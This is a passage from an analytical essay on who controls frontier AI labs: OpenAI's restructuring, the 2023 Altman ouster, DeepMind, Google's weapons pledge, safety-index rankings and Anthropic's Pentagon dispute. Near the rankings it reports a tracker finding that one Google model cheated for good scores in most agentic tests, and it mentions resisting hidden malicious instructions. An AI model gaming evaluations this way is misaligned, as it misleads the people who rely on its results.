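The two attorneys general had a say because they oversee charities, and OpenAI wanted assurance that they would not object. Delaware's Kathleen Jennings set out her conditions in Delaware News (2025). The foundation had to keep control, and the company's mission had to be identical to the foundation's. She also wanted the safety mission to take priority over the company's financial interests.

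These conditions seem to have changed the outcome. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, compared the final terms with OpenAI's first proposal, under which the charitable mission would not have taken precedence over commercial goals. The final certificate makes the mission the company's public benefit goal. The officials had wanted different terms from OpenAI and got much of what they wanted, although they owned no shares. OpenAI was also under pressure from critics and lawsuits, so the officials may not have been the only cause. They changed the rules for making decisions, which is not the same as changing a decision about a model.

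Under one of the new rules, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to change its safety procedures and can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But Stokel-Walker points out that Altman, or someone he designates, ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough, after an internal group has assessed the risks. The committee has to learn of a problem and choose to intervene. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that the veto will matter only when the committee is well informed.

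The overlap between the two boards also limits the foundation's independence. At the time of the recapitalisation, the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends company board meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised that a second director would do the same within a year. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, also observes without voting, so OpenAI seems to have kept the promise about a month before the deadline. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but says of the shared directors that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

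The terms might not last. An expert quoted by Fortune in June said that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock market listing at a good price, they would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the terms. OpenAI has since delayed its listing, and Altman attributed the delay to safety concerns. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that the company's first report on how well it was serving its mission had still not appeared.

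### Founders with extra votes

The founders of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX control shareholder votes, and therefore the choice of directors. These companies have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation.

At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold shares that carry ten votes each. If a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 10 of them with ten votes each, the founder has 100 votes and everyone else has 90. The founder therefore has 53% of the votes with a tenth of the shares. If the company sold another 50 ordinary shares, the founder's percentage of the votes would fall to 42%. Alphabet avoids some of this dilution by issuing shares with no votes. Anthropic's Class F avoids it entirely because it carries 50.1% of the votes whatever else the company issues.

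Musk's majority of the votes at SpaceX gives him control of xAI. The Straits Times contrasts this with Anthropic, whose founders have to agree among themselves. Musk alone could change any of the five decisions at xAI, whereas Amodei would need colleagues' support if a matter came to a shareholder vote.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Position of other large investors | Separate body with a say |
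|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four of seven; the founders normally decide the other three | Class A holders share 49.9% of general votes; Amazon and Google ordinarily have none | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | The foundation | Microsoft's 27% doesn't let it appoint directors | Foundation and its safety committee |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, through his voting majority | Can't outvote Musk | None |
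| Alphabet (Google) | Its founders, through ten-vote shares | Can't outvote the founders together | None |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through ten-vote shares | Can't outvote Zuckerberg | None |

Investors have become used to such terms. Finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg, found that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That may be because founder control helps a company, or because only founders of very promising companies can get investors to accept it.

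For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over the same issue. The dispute was about social media, but it suggests that a founder with enough votes to safely ignore investors may still have to give way to the law.

### Suppliers that lend and invest

Anthropic's founders can outvote its investors, but the company still depends on others for computing power. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports commitments to buy or lease compute of more than $70 billion over the next 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. Mowshowitz's total is lower, roughly $800 billion. Either total is very large for a company that had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would bring in $67 billion, slightly less than the compute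 commitments for the next 12 months.

Some suppliers also finance the purchases. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash rent for the chips it leases to an Anthropic subsidiary. Interest accrues at 9% a year and is added to the debt each quarter, so a billion dollars of deferred rent would grow to about $1.09 billion after one year and $1.43 billion after four. The rate is 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", so new borrowing becomes more expensive if Anthropic gets into difficulty with Broadcom.

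Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Amazon's funding depends partly on computing capacity, and Amazon has capped its stake at 12%. With such funding terms, either company can affect Anthropic's pace without a vote. If a long safety delay caused Anthropic to miss a revenue target, it might lose some of Google's money, and its managers would know that when they considered the delay. The strength of this incentive depends on the targets, which Anthropic has redacted from the published contracts, along with many of the prices.

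At present Anthropic probably has enough cash to withstand missing a target. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and the shares it sold in November brought in about $92 billion more before fees. He attributes the company's $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 to its rising share price, which forced it to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares, and says that its cash flow was positive. Business Today blames most of the loss on the cost of data centres, which would suggest that Anthropic badly needs funding. Mowshowitz's explanation is more plausible, because Anthropic spent only about $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the whole of the third quarter.

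By Hart's account of financing, a company's funders should have the least influence at this stage. The risk for Anthropic comes later, because it must pay for the compute even if demand disappoints. If sales stopped growing, Anthropic would owe its suppliers money it could not easily pay, and they could ask for a lot in exchange for more time. But the contracts also oblige the suppliers to deliver, which protects Anthropic against a provider that would rather favour its own models. Anthropic also has several suppliers, so it is in a better position than OpenAI was when Microsoft was its only cloud provider.

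### Slowing down alone

As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning that its AI systems would improve their successors, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not carry out most of Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development unless the rest of the industry joins in. The exception is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, which Anthropic will accept even if other companies do not.

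This supports the view that competition sets the pace, but Anthropic has reasons to present itself that way. Investors want to hear that it intends to win, and the claim that rivals would build AI anyway is a convenient answer to critics who ask why a company so worried about AI keeps building it. Still, Anthropic could face lawsuits for misleading investors about its plans, so it probably means what it says about the need for automated research.

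But in the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that its public benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, and that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves if something goes wrong, so the warnings are weak evidence of how often Anthropic expects to do these things. Mowshowitz thinks the company is understating its willingness to accept costs for safety, to look more normal to investors.

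Anthropic's conduct falls between the two. It delayed its next model's pretraining without waiting for others to do the same. This is consistent with refusing to slow down alone if the refusal applies only to delays long enough for rivals to take the lead. The founders have the votes to accept a longer delay, but the filing suggests that they don't currently want one unless others delay too.

### From a legal right to a decision

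Even a complete set of contracts would leave it unclear who makes some of the five decisions. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker he had not seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. If they don't have to, the trust's influence over a release depends on whether its directors hear about the problem in time and insist on discussing it.

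The trust's effect also depends on who the trustees are. Anthropic's founders helped select the first ones, and trustees now elect their own successors. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Trustees who share the founders' views might protect the mission from investors but never oppose the founders. The trust could then work as written for years without anyone learning whether it would act against the founders.

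OpenAI's previous board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back within days. The governing documents that gave the board this right did not indicate that employees and investors could undo its decision so quickly.

Anthropic's founders are also unlikely to settle many disagreements by a formal vote. They left OpenAI together in 2020, and some have known each other for more than a decade. If one of them privately talks the others out of a release, there will be no vote to disclose. Now that Anthropic is listed, it must report the results of shareholder votes and the departure of directors, so outsiders would find out if the trust replaced a director, but not if a director changed his mind after a call from Google.

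## What happened when owners, boards, investors and staff disagreed

When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, lawyers put hundreds of pages of emails, texts and diaries into evidence (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Some of them concern November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. That is now the best-documented fight over control of a frontier lab. Two disputes at Google are less well documented but worth comparing because they had different winners.

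### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI was a non-profit whose board controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Helen Toner, then a director, says in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* that the board existed to put the company's public mission first. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told jurors that Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI gave it broad access to the technology but no operational control (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026).

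Three directors had left earlier that year, leaving six, so four votes were enough to remove Altman. On Friday 17 November Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. People who described the conflict to BNN Bloomberg (2023) said Altman had told some directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley disputed. OpenAI said Altman remembered these conversations very differently.

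So the directors' main complaint was that they couldn't trust what Altman told them, not that he had made a particular decision about a model. But a board can't oversee such decisions without information it can trust. Toner has said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the executives already had real authority over releases, and dismissing the chief executive was one of the few powers the board could use without their help.

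The directors didn't warn Nadella beforehand, and he thought they should have. Altman negotiated with them over the weekend but failed. Early on Monday, Nadella announced that he had hired Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new research group at Microsoft. By that evening, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Altman and Brockman unless the directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed it too. The other directors held out until Tuesday night, when they agreed to Altman's return.

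| Party | What it wanted | Legal power | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four directors | Altman's removal | Could dismiss him | Altman returned and three of them left the board; D'Angelo stayed |
| Altman | His job back and a different board | A board seat until his dismissal | His job at once, his seat in 2024 |
| Staff | Altman back and the directors gone | None, apart from the right to resign | Nearly everything |
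| Microsoft | Continued service, and Altman kept away from its rivals | Rights to the technology, but no vote | Both |
| Venture investors | Altman back at OpenAI | No vote on the board | Altman's return |

### Did capital win, or did staff?

One interpretation is that financial interests outweighed OpenAI's charter. Employees were selling shares to investors at a valuation of $86 billion and had not yet been paid. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged that the sale was almost certain to fail without Altman, so many of those who signed the letter had a lot of money at stake. She also wrote that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter, though that claim rests on her reporting alone. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, Microsoft had promised jobs to all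 the signatories, so they took little risk by signing.

Microsoft's contract may have mattered as much as its job offers. OpenAI's board had legal control of the models, but Microsoft had its own rights to the technology and the computers to run it. The board could therefore do little to stop its former employees from continuing much of their work at Microsoft. In the interview that Musk's lawyer quoted at trial, Nadella said Microsoft was below, above and around OpenAI. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he said he meant the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had a position in it if OpenAI had imploded.

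The other interpretation is that staff won. Fortune (2023) attributed the outcome to the threat of a brain drain. Investors had no vote, and their interests differed. On Monday morning Shontell thought the venture capitalists were probably the biggest losers, since they could not fund a new company for Altman if he worked at Microsoft. Microsoft could accept that arrangement, although it too risked losing part of its investment. It was the staff who insisted that Altman return to OpenAI itself. They could also leave for Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, had offered to match their pay.

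Microsoft also needed OpenAI's researchers. Nadella testified that the company could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and had taken on a "massive dependency", the technology site GeekWire reported. In Emerson's terms, that dependence gave the researchers power over their largest investor, while OpenAI's need for computers gave Microsoft power over OpenAI.

The two interpretations are hard to separate because the employees were also shareholders and everything happened within a few days. Nobody knows how many would have signed without the share sale or without Microsoft's promise. The directors also never persuaded executives and employees that Altman should go, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey. A board with better evidence, or more willingness to share it, might have kept enough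 of the staff to survive.

On balance, the staff's threat seems to have been the immediate cause. The investors' money gave staff a reason to make the threat and meant they would lose little by carrying it out. On either interpretation, the charter did not decide the outcome, but it did give the directors some leverage. Employees could not remove them, so the directors had to agree to leave, and they used this to bargain over who would replace them.

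### Who chose the new directors

Pfeffer and Salancik predicted that outsiders who control a critical resource will influence who gets the top jobs. A text thread from 21 November 2023 provides unusually direct evidence on this prediction. In it, Altman, still out of his job, discussed possible directors with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. GeekWire published the names after the court unsealed them.

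Microsoft's technology chief gave a "strong, strong no" to putting Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, on the board. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who became a director in March 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the economist Larry Summers was too risky, but Summers joined anyway. Altman didn't much like the proposed board either, but he told the Microsoft executives that he would accept it to save the company and asked whether they could accept it too.

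Nadella said in court that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, which is legally correct. But Altman's question shows that he cared about Microsoft's reaction before settling the matter, and claims about silent influence usually lack such evidence. Microsoft seems to have been able to keep people with ties to its rivals off the board, but it couldn't keep Summers off.

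This is harder to connect to any of the five decisions. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his candidates had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety had been the problem. A board that Microsoft had helped to choose might have been more relaxed about release dates, but the thread contains nothing about them.

### The fight over OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI's founders were arguing about money and control long before 2023. Early in 2018 Musk, who gave $38 million in all, proposed taking control, either through a majority stake in a profit-making company or by folding OpenAI into Tesla. His co-founders refused, and he left. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) recounts this as background to his lawsuit. They turned him down even though the lab badly needed money. When the judge asked whether OpenAI could have succeeded without a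 lot of capital, Sutskever compared the difference capital made to the difference between an ant and a cat.

Microsoft then invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft accepted limits on its profits and had no control of the board. By 2024 OpenAI wanted far more money than investors would provide on those terms. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation and end the non-profit's control of it, giving the non-profit shares in exchange. OpenAI's leaders said they needed this change to raise more capital. SoftBank announced in 2025 that it could halve an investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

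Former employees, academics and charities objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could go to court. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. When the conversion went through in October, investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their returns, and the foundation kept formal control through its right to appoint directors. SoftBank's condition evidently required restructuring but not the foundation's removal, which suggests that investors cared less about who appointed the board than OpenAI's first proposal implied.

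Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, reverse OpenAI's restructuring and send more than $130 billion to the non-profit. By then he owned xAI, a competitor, and OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to sabotage a rival. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. He could not recover for harm before August 2021 on one claim, November 2021 on another and August 2022 on a third, and jurors thought any harm had come before those dates. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable trust also failed, according to Fortune (2026).

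Musk correctly complained that nobody had ruled on the merits, and he said he would appeal. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that two law professors testified they saw nothing wrong with the profit-making arm, which had made the non-profit very rich. But the judge kept out most questions about the 2025 conversion, which happened after Musk had sued. The case therefore shows that a donor could not use the courts to reverse OpenAI's direction, at least not so late. Whether a court would enforce the charitable mission against OpenAI's managers is still untested.

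### DeepMind's bid for independence

After Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders spent much of the next seven years trying to regain some independence, without success. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed the kind of legal structure that non-profit groups use, arguing that a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group.

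Google owned DeepMind, which gave it almost all the formal power, and it also funded the lab. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed. The founders could have resigned, and some of the staff might have gone with them. But nobody publicly threatened a mass departure, and no company offered to hire everyone and provide the computers and technology they needed, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff. This contrast fits Hart and Moore's theory well, because Google could deny DeepMind's researchers access to everything they had built, while OpenAI's board could not do that to its own researchers.

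DeepMind's leaders did not necessarily lose influence when they failed to win independence from Google. Google put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the merged group, so he now directs the development of Gemini and has much more compute than an independent lab could easily have bought. An owner that refuses to give up legal control may still delegate many decisions. An independent DeepMind would also have needed another funder, so it might not have chosen differently.

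### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Google's employees got its managers to change one of the five decisions, who may use the system. Google had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter demanding that Google leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Employees had no vote on the contract, but in June Diane Greene, whom Microsoft later opposed for OpenAI's board, told staff that Google would not renew it. Days later Google published AI principles that included a promise not to build weapons.

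In February 2025 Google removed the promise. Hassabis and a colleague said the reason was that countries were competing for leadership in AI and democracies should lead. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, held a majority of the shareholder votes in both years, so a change of ownership can't explain the reversal.

Employees had probably lost some of their bargaining power. Google laid off 12,000 people in 2023 and dismissed about 50 in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel's government. About 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter against military contracts in 2024 but did not get what they asked for. A DeepMind engineer has since told a British employment tribunal that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its work for Israel. Google disputes this.

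But Google's competitors were changing their policies at the same time. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept limits that led to a dispute with the Pentagon. Since the four companies have different owners and different relations with their staff, military demand and the fear that rivals would meet it explain the change better than anything particular to Google. Staff power may still explain why Google's promise lasted as long as it did.

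The Maven contract was also small compared with Google's revenue, so giving it up cost little. Employees seem most likely to win when they are hard to replace and what they object to is worth little to the company. OpenAI's staff had a different advantage in 2023, because most of the investors wanted the same outcome.

### Do differently owned companies behave differently?

It takes a comparison across companies, not a single dispute, to show whether one type of owner generally leads to different conduct. The most convenient source for this is the index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and current harms. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew about, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute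 averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Who has control | Overall score | Governance grade | Own safety framework | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust and founders | 2.66 (C+) | B | Yes | None |
| OpenAI | Foundation | 2.28 (C) | C | Yes | A few smaller models |
| Google DeepMind | Listed conglomerate with founder votes | 2.01 (C) | C- | Yes | Smaller models |
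| Meta | One founder, listed | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | Yes | Llama models |
| Z.ai | Listed company | 0.88 (D-) | F | No | Main models |
| Alibaba Cloud | Listed conglomerate | 0.87 (D-) | D- | No | Many models |
| xAI | One founder | 0.65 (F) | F | Yes | Older models |
| DeepSeek | One founder | 0.47 (F) | F | No | Main models |
| Mistral | Founders and private investors | 0.33 (F) | F | No | Many models |

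The two companies with a trust or a foundation have the two highest scores, averaging 2.47 against 0.93 for the other seven. If structure had nothing to do with the scores, there would be a 1 in 36 chance of these two ranking highest.

Part of this is circular, because one of the indicators is the company's legal structure, but that doesn't matter much. Without the governance domain, the published letter grades for the other five domains average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.5 for xAI. The top four stay in the same order, but OpenAI, which is controlled by a foundation, is hardly ahead of Google DeepMind, which belongs to a listed conglomerate.

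A bigger problem is that founders choose their companies' legal structures. People who worried about dangerous AI set up OpenAI as a charity, and some of them later left to found Anthropic and gave it a trust. They would probably have published more about safety under any legal form. Both companies are also young, American and dependent on selling AI, and they recruited from the same circle of researchers. With only nine companies, no statistical method can separate the effect of the trust or foundation from these other factors. A cleaner comparison would need a company whose founders cared just as much about safety but chose an ordinary structure, or one whose founders cared little about safety but which had a trust.

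Companies also get higher grades for disclosing more. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and they have the five highest scores. On whistleblowing policies, where the institute gave zero points for missing information, Anthropic got 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while xAI got 1.0. Companies with three very different types of owner have almost the same written policy. Practice can differ from the policy, though. Meta has obtained an order under which a former director could owe $50,000 each time she disparages the company.

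The rankings also don't hold up on every measure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from Gray Swan, a safety start-up, that tests how models behave as agents. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated to get a good score in 62.8% of cases, compared with 4.1% for two Anthropic models and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions that attackers had hidden in the material they were reading. OpenAI's first place calls for some caution because Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's safety committee, although Gray Swan says it funds its public tests independently.

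Ownership is a poor predictor of whether a company releases its models' weights. Google and Meta are both listed companies whose founders control the votes, yet Google kept its leading Gemini models closed while Meta gave away Llama for years. DeepSeek belongs to one man and Z.ai has public shareholders, but both publish the weights of their main models. Country and market position look like better predictors. A company whose models are somewhat behind the best can't charge much for access and may gain more if many developers build on its work.

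Conduct can also change a lot while control stays the same. Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout its rise from sixth to fourth place between the last two editions of the index, and the reviewers noticed a change of attitude after the company reshuffled its AI leadership. xAI fell from fourth to seventh under Musk. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C around the time of its conversion, but its score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 that a C+ represents, so the decline may have been tiny.

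Types of owner differ most clearly in how easily they can change the rules. In May 2024 xAI ended its status as a benefit corporation without announcing it, and a year later it was still describing itself to a court as one. OpenAI's conversion took ten months and needed the consent of two attorneys general, and the company didn't get everything it had proposed. A foundation or trust may make it harder for a company to abandon a commitment quietly, even if it does little to improve ordinary conduct.

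Companies have still abandoned commitments in public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each promised to pause if their models came close to certain dangers, but by mid-2026 all four had weakened or dropped the promise, and some had made it depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it. The retreat is what one would expect if competition sets the pace. The companies may also have copied one another once Anthropic, the highest-graded of them, had given up its promise to pause even if competitors did not.

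## What happened when the US government and AI companies disagreed

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but in early 2026 it refused to drop two limits on how the US military could use Claude. The government then tried to exclude the company from all federal work, and Anthropic sued. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The military dispute is the better test of state power, because the two sides openly disagreed and judges reviewed the evidence.

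### A contract with two limits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the facts. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a version of Claude for national security customers in March 2025. Its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

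Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its rules for ordinary customers. They allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would pick a target and launch the strike by itself. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of blocking a prohibited use.

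In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December until March. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons. As models improve, the argument about weapons could stop applying, while the one about surveillance would become stronger.

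On 9 January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow any lawful use. The order probably made it harder for Anthropic to get a concession, because a concession would have been an exception to a rule for all suppliers.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose product endangers government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to serve the military without the restrictions. The two threats seem contradictory, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to military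 systems and the second treats it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### The measures of February and March

President Trump announced on social media at 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two different laws.

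| Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for some to phase them out | Lin ruled that it was unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic | The government conceded that no statute allowed this |
| Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under Section 3252 of the defence procurement laws | Lin ruled it unlawful on 27 August |
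| Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing | An appeals court upheld it on 25 September |

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was potentially the most damaging of these. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so if they had taken his words literally, they would have had to stop supplying Anthropic with computing power or give up their military business. This fits Pfeffer and Salancik's resource dependence theory, since Hegseth was trying to control a company through others on which it depended. The government later asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote, because he had no authority to order it. But Hegseth had not withdrawn the order, and in March the government's lawyers had refused to accept an injunction against it.

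Agencies including the Treasury and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, obeyed Trump and cut off Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

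Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the measures before her. Those measures did not include the designation under Section 4713, which Anthropic had to challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). On 8 April three of its judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military supply during an active conflict. Anthropic could therefore keep working for other agencies, but not for the Pentagon.

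Meanwhile, some officials kept dealing with Anthropic. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo that called the company an unacceptable security threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April Anthropic discussed its new Mythos model with the White House, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. Different parts of the government had different aims, and some evidently wanted access to Anthropic's best model more than they wanted to punish the company.

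### Why two laws gave two results

According to Lawfare, no court had interpreted either law before, and there was no known case of the government designating a domestic company under either one. Differences in wording between the two similar-looking laws decided much of the outcome.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
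| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of government information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |
| Who ruled | Lin, in San Francisco | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit |

Lin thought that Congress had aimed Section 3252 at covert acts such as hiding malicious code, and that Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms did not make it a potential saboteur. The evidence for the designation was also thin. It rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government did not rebut this, but argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future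 version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and that many other software suppliers could pose the same danger.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that the Pentagon had ample grounds for its decision under Section 4713. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as Anthropic does, counts as manipulating the product's design and operation, even if the motive is good. Katsas acknowledged that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive, but he thought Section 4713 didn't require one.

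Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed what kind of manipulation Congress had in mind. Suppose a park forbids visitors to "trap, poison or otherwise handle" its birds, and a vet bandages a bird's broken wing. The vet has broken the rule under Katsas's method because she handled a bird, but not under Henderson's, because "trap" and "poison" show that the rule is about harming birds.

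All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could apply to any of them, and the secretary would choose which ones to exclude. The National Law Review notes that it might also apply to an ordinary software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Henderson's warning that a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". If she is right, the ruling gives the Pentagon a bargaining tool against every lab that sells to it, including those that have never had a dispute with it.

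The two courts also seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can control Claude when the military uses it, partly because they were describing different stages. Anthropic decides what a model will refuse before delivering it, and can't change that model afterwards. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the D.C. Circuit asked in April about Anthropic's influence both before and after delivery. Lin's findings largely resolve the fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off during a battle. They are less helpful on whether the company would train the next version to refuse an order, although the Pentagon's own testing might reveal that.

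Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In the one incident Lin describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas also relied on a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Michael's evidence was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. These incidents are weak evidence that Claude would fail in wartime, but they gave the Pentagon some reason to ask whether it would.

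### Did the government punish a refusal or a speech?

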